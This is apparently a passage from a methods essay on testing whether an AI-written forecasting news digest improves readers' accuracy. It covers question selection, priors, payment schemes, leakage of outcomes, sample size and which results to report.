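Researchers who write questions after reading the news will favor dramatic events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. Before the shutdown, it would have been reasonable to forecast the company's third-quarter revenue. Someone writing questions from later news is unlikely to ask about it, because reporters have stopped covering the company. Questions written from news can also be absurdly specific. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

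A better method is for someone who never sees the digest to write the questions a month ahead. They could work from calendars of central-bank meetings, elections and company results, and from templates such as "Will this government still be in office at the end of next month?" The researcher would then draw questions at random and give each a random reading date. On that date, the AI would write its entry from the news published so far.

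Many dates will have no important news about the question. These cases should stay in the trial because they can reveal whether a digest leads readers to change their minds over trivial stories. Including them also doesn't reduce statistical power much. If half the questions have no relevant news and readers rightly don't change their beliefs on them, the trial needs about twice as many questions in total, but no more questions with news.

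The mix of subjects in the trial's questions should also match what the digest covers. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count in which 3,220 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Good results on such a set would be weak evidence that a business news digest works.

Finally, the researcher should score questions only after their deadlines. "Will the minister resign by June?" can be settled in March only if the answer is yes, so an early analysis of resolved questions will include too many events that happened. Conversely, Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could work out some answers in old question sets from the fact that they were already known. This made at least 10% of the questions in one set trivial.

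### Recording the prior

Asking readers for a probability before they read may make them reluctant to change it, but without first answers a researcher can't measure individual updates. One solution is to ask everyone for a final answer and only a random half of each group for a first one. If the two halves' final answers differ on average, asking for first answers has changed the result.

The main comparison doesn't depend on first answers, because random assignment makes the groups about equally accurate at the start. The difference between their final Brier scores therefore estimates the difference in their accuracy gains.

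Abeliuk and colleagues went further and estimated the missing priors. They treated the forecasts of people who had not seen the machine's forecast as the beliefs that everyone else would have had. They assumed that

final forecast = α × prior + (1 − α) × machine's forecast

and found an average α of 0.86, so people gave the machine a weight of only 0.14. If everyone moves the same share of the way, the variance of their forecasts should shrink by a factor of α². It fell from 0.073 to 0.052, which implies an α of 0.84, close to the estimate. This method gives an average weight for a group, but it can't identify which readers overshot. Some first answers are still necessary for that.

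Readers will anchor less on their initial answers if they give them a few days earlier, among many other questions, and don't see them again before giving their final answers. The no-news group then shows how much beliefs change over those days without the digest.

### Paying for accuracy

A prize for the most accurate reader encourages exaggeration. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he claims 95% instead, he wins if the event does happen. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games was similarly strategic. He modeled what the other contestants would submit, then picked the forecasts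 most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. They design lotteries that make honesty the best strategy. A trial doesn't need to find its most accurate reader, so it can use a simpler method. After the outcomes are known, the researcher draws one question at random for each reader and offers a fixed prize, which the reader wins with probability equal to 1 minus their Brier score on that question. Readers don't compete with each other, and each has the best chance of winning if they answer honestly.

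But people don't always see it that way. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested such a lottery with an $8 prize. They told participants the true probability of an event, so they could see who reported it honestly. Someone who is told 80% and reports 80% has an 84% chance of winning. Reporting 70% lowers this only to 83%, so an error of ten points costs eight cents on average. Reporting 70% also makes winning depend less on whether the event happens, which may appeal to some people.

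When the researchers spelled out these payoffs, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth, according to an earlier version of the paper by Danz and colleagues. The false reports tended toward 50%. Participants were more honest when they didn't see the detailed payoffs. A replication report confirms the tendency toward 50%, but it reanalyzes the original data rather than running a new experiment.

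The same error could hide overshoot in a trial of a digest, because a reader whose belief has moved to 90% might report 80%. The researcher should tell readers that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize, and show the formula only to those who ask.

People may answer honestly without being paid. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which these elaborate methods did not always produce better data than simply asking people. But that study, like Danz and colleagues', gave people the information they needed to work out the probability. Forecasting real events takes more effort, so payment seems more useful there.

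### Keeping the outcome hidden

The safest trial uses events that haven't happened yet. Having the AI write digests about last year's news would save time, but later information can leak in even when its searches are restricted to pages from before each outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this restriction on 393 resolved questions. Google's date filter let through important later information on 71% of them, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated without a new date, and others linked to recent stories in the margin. An AI's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away. That difference is 14 times an accuracy gain of 0.01, so even a few leaks could make a trial appear to succeed when the digest didn't help.

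Turning off search isn't enough, because the AI may remember the outcome from its training. Companies publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues show that these dates are unreliable and recommend using the model's release date instead. Old news is also a problem with human readers, because they remember who won last year's election. Questions obscure enough for them to have forgotten the answers would be a poor test of a news digest.

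In a live trial, the publisher also needs to prove that nobody edited a digest afterwards. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have forecasters publish a coded fingerprint of their forecasts before the deadline and reveal the forecasts later. Forecasts edited in between would no longer match the fingerprint. A publisher could do the same with each day's digest.

If the AI can see current market prices, it may copy them as its targets, so the researcher should save the price on each reading date and compare it with the target.

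### Asking again weeks later

A digest's effect might disappear by the following week, or the digest might teach readers something they can use without it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility. In that study, 300 beginners judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, mostly near 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

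The miscalibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two. Discrimination did not clearly improve more in that group than in the others. People in that group seem to have learned mainly to be less extreme, even though the probabilities they saw described the AI badly. Readers may therefore not learn the most from a digest's most accurate numbers. The test came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

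A follow-up after about a month should ask again about the original events that are still undecided, to see whether the updates lasted. By then the other groups may have caught up through ordinary news, in which case the digest's benefit was to inform its readers sooner. The follow-up should also ask about new events, without providing a digest, to see whether readers have become better forecasters. For readers who saw altered targets, it can also check whether the debriefing worked.

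Some people will drop out. If the less interested readers in the source-article group quit because the articles are long, those who remain will probably be better forecasters than average, and the articles will look more useful than they are. The researcher should report how many people left each group and how accurate their earlier answers were.

### How many questions?

Suppose the average gain on a question varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 0.01. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is

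(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.01² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Because the gain is squared, detecting a gain of 0.005 instead of 0.02 raises the number of questions needed from 196 to 3,136.

The earlier formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10 when readers move ten points on average and the event has a 50% chance of happening. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a 15-point gap between a forecaster and the market, and calculate that 1,392 questions are needed to detect an edge of 0.01. They test only for improvement, but a trial of a digest should also be able to detect harm, which would raise their figure to about 1,760.

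Recruiting more readers can't make up for having too few questions, since each question still has only one outcome. If the bank unexpectedly leaves rates alone, everyone who moved toward a cut loses together. With *Q* questions and *R* readers answering each one, the typical error in the average gain is

√(0.10²/Q + s²/(Q × R))

where *s* is how much the gain varies between readers on the same question. More readers shrink only the second term. The table assumes that *s* is 0.20.

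| Questions | Readers per question | Total answers | Smallest gain the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.040 |
| 784 | 20 | 15,680 | 0.011 |
| 784 | 200 | 156,800 | 0.010 |

A trial that asked six yes-or-no questions could reliably detect only gains above about 0.11, however many people took part. Schoenegger and colleagues also gave their 991 participants six questions, though theirs asked for quantities.

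The 784 questions also have to be independent. If they come in sets of *m* related questions, and the gains within a set have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1.9, so the trial needs about 1,490 questions. Some events affect questions that look unrelated. Paleka and colleagues point out that the 2024 US presidential election influenced many political and economic outcomes in 2025, so a forecaster who assumed the right winner would have looked skilled on all of them. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. A digest that predicts a recession all year needs to be tested the same way, because that one prediction, if lucky, could account for its whole gain.

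A trial needs far fewer questions if every group answers the same ones. If Brier scores typically vary by 0.20 from question to question, two groups answering different questions would each need about 6,300 to detect a difference of 0.01. When they answer the same questions, a surprising outcome worsens both groups' scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the comparison. The remaining noise depends on how far apart their answers are. To detect the same 0.01 difference, groups that differ by ten points on even-chance questions need 784 questions, and groups that differ by five points need 196. But groups with similar answers also can't differ as much in accuracy, so the comparison between strengths and directions may still need a large trial.

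Seven groups allow many comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false positive. The researcher should name the most important comparison in advance. Treating six comparisons as equally important would require a stricter test, which would raise the number of questions needed from 784 to about 1,210.

Such a trial would be expensive but possible. At 15 new questions a week, 784 questions would take about a year. Forecasters in the IARPA trial earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts. At $4 for each pair of answers, seven groups with 20 readers per question would cost about $440,000, and three groups about $190,000. A publisher with less money should cut groups before it cuts questions. For a digest that prints strengths, the no-news, plain-summary and strength groups would be good ones to keep.

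### What to report

No single result is enough, because a publisher could improve any one of them without helping readers.

| Result | How a publisher could make it look good | What would reveal the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | Cover only subjects on which readers start out badly wrong | A comparison with the base rate |
| Calibration | Move readers to the base rate on every question | Discrimination near zero |
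| Discrimination | Get readers to rank events correctly but with absurd probabilities | Poor calibration |
| Overshoot | Print so little that nobody moves | An accuracy gain near zero |
| Gap to copying the AI | Use a poor AI, which readers can easily match | The AI's own score |
| Spread across readers | Move everyone to the same wrong answer | A negative accuracy gain |

The simplest way to inflate a forecasting score is to choose easy questions. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* notes that the forecasting site Manifold's Brier score gets worse with every market on a coin flip and better with every market on a 20-sided die. The accuracy gain is harder to inflate this way, because readers who already know the odds gain nothing from a digest on either question. But if readers give a 20% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, printing the base rate once will produce a gain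 of 0.0225, more than twice the gain that the 784 questions are meant to detect.

Rare events also cause the opposite problem. Paleka and colleagues compare a forecaster who perfectly predicts events with a 5% chance to one whose Brier score on even-chance questions improves from 0.25 to 0.15. The first improves by only 0.0475 per question and the second by 0.10, so an average over equal numbers of both kinds of question favors the second. A digest that gives excellent warnings about bank failures could rank below one that is fairly good on football. Researchers should therefore publish separate results for rare and common events.

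Scoring forecasters on calibration alone can favor the less informed one. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Because 20% of the favorites win rather than the forecast 10%, this forecaster is less well calibrated, but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

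To measure overshoot, the researcher can compare how far readers moved with how far they should have moved. Nobody knows the right distance on a single question, but an average over many questions can estimate it. With prior *p*, posterior *q* and outcome *o*, let

b = sum of (o − p)(q − p) / sum of (q − p)²

If *b* is 1, the updates were the right size on average. A value between 0 and 1 means that readers overshot, a value above 1 means that they didn't move far enough, and a negative value means that they tended to move the wrong way. Some algebra connects this to the accuracy gain:

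average gain = (2b − 1) × average squared update

For readers who typically move 16 points, a *b* of 1 gives a gain of 0.026, a *b* of 0.7 gives a gain of 0.010, and a *b* of 0.5 gives no gain. The researcher should calculate *b* separately for weak and strong stories. Otherwise, overreaction to weak stories and underreaction to strong ones could cancel out and produce a seemingly perfect *b* of 1.

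An average gain can also hide a group of readers who do badly, as in the pilot by Ming. But some readers will look worse off by chance alone. If each reader answers 40 questions and their gain has a standard deviation of 0.16 across questions, a digest that gives every reader a true average gain of 0.01 will appear to have harmed about 35% of them. To find the readers who are really worse off, the researcher can split the questions into two halves, pick out the readers who lost accuracy on one half, and check whether they also lost accuracy on the other.
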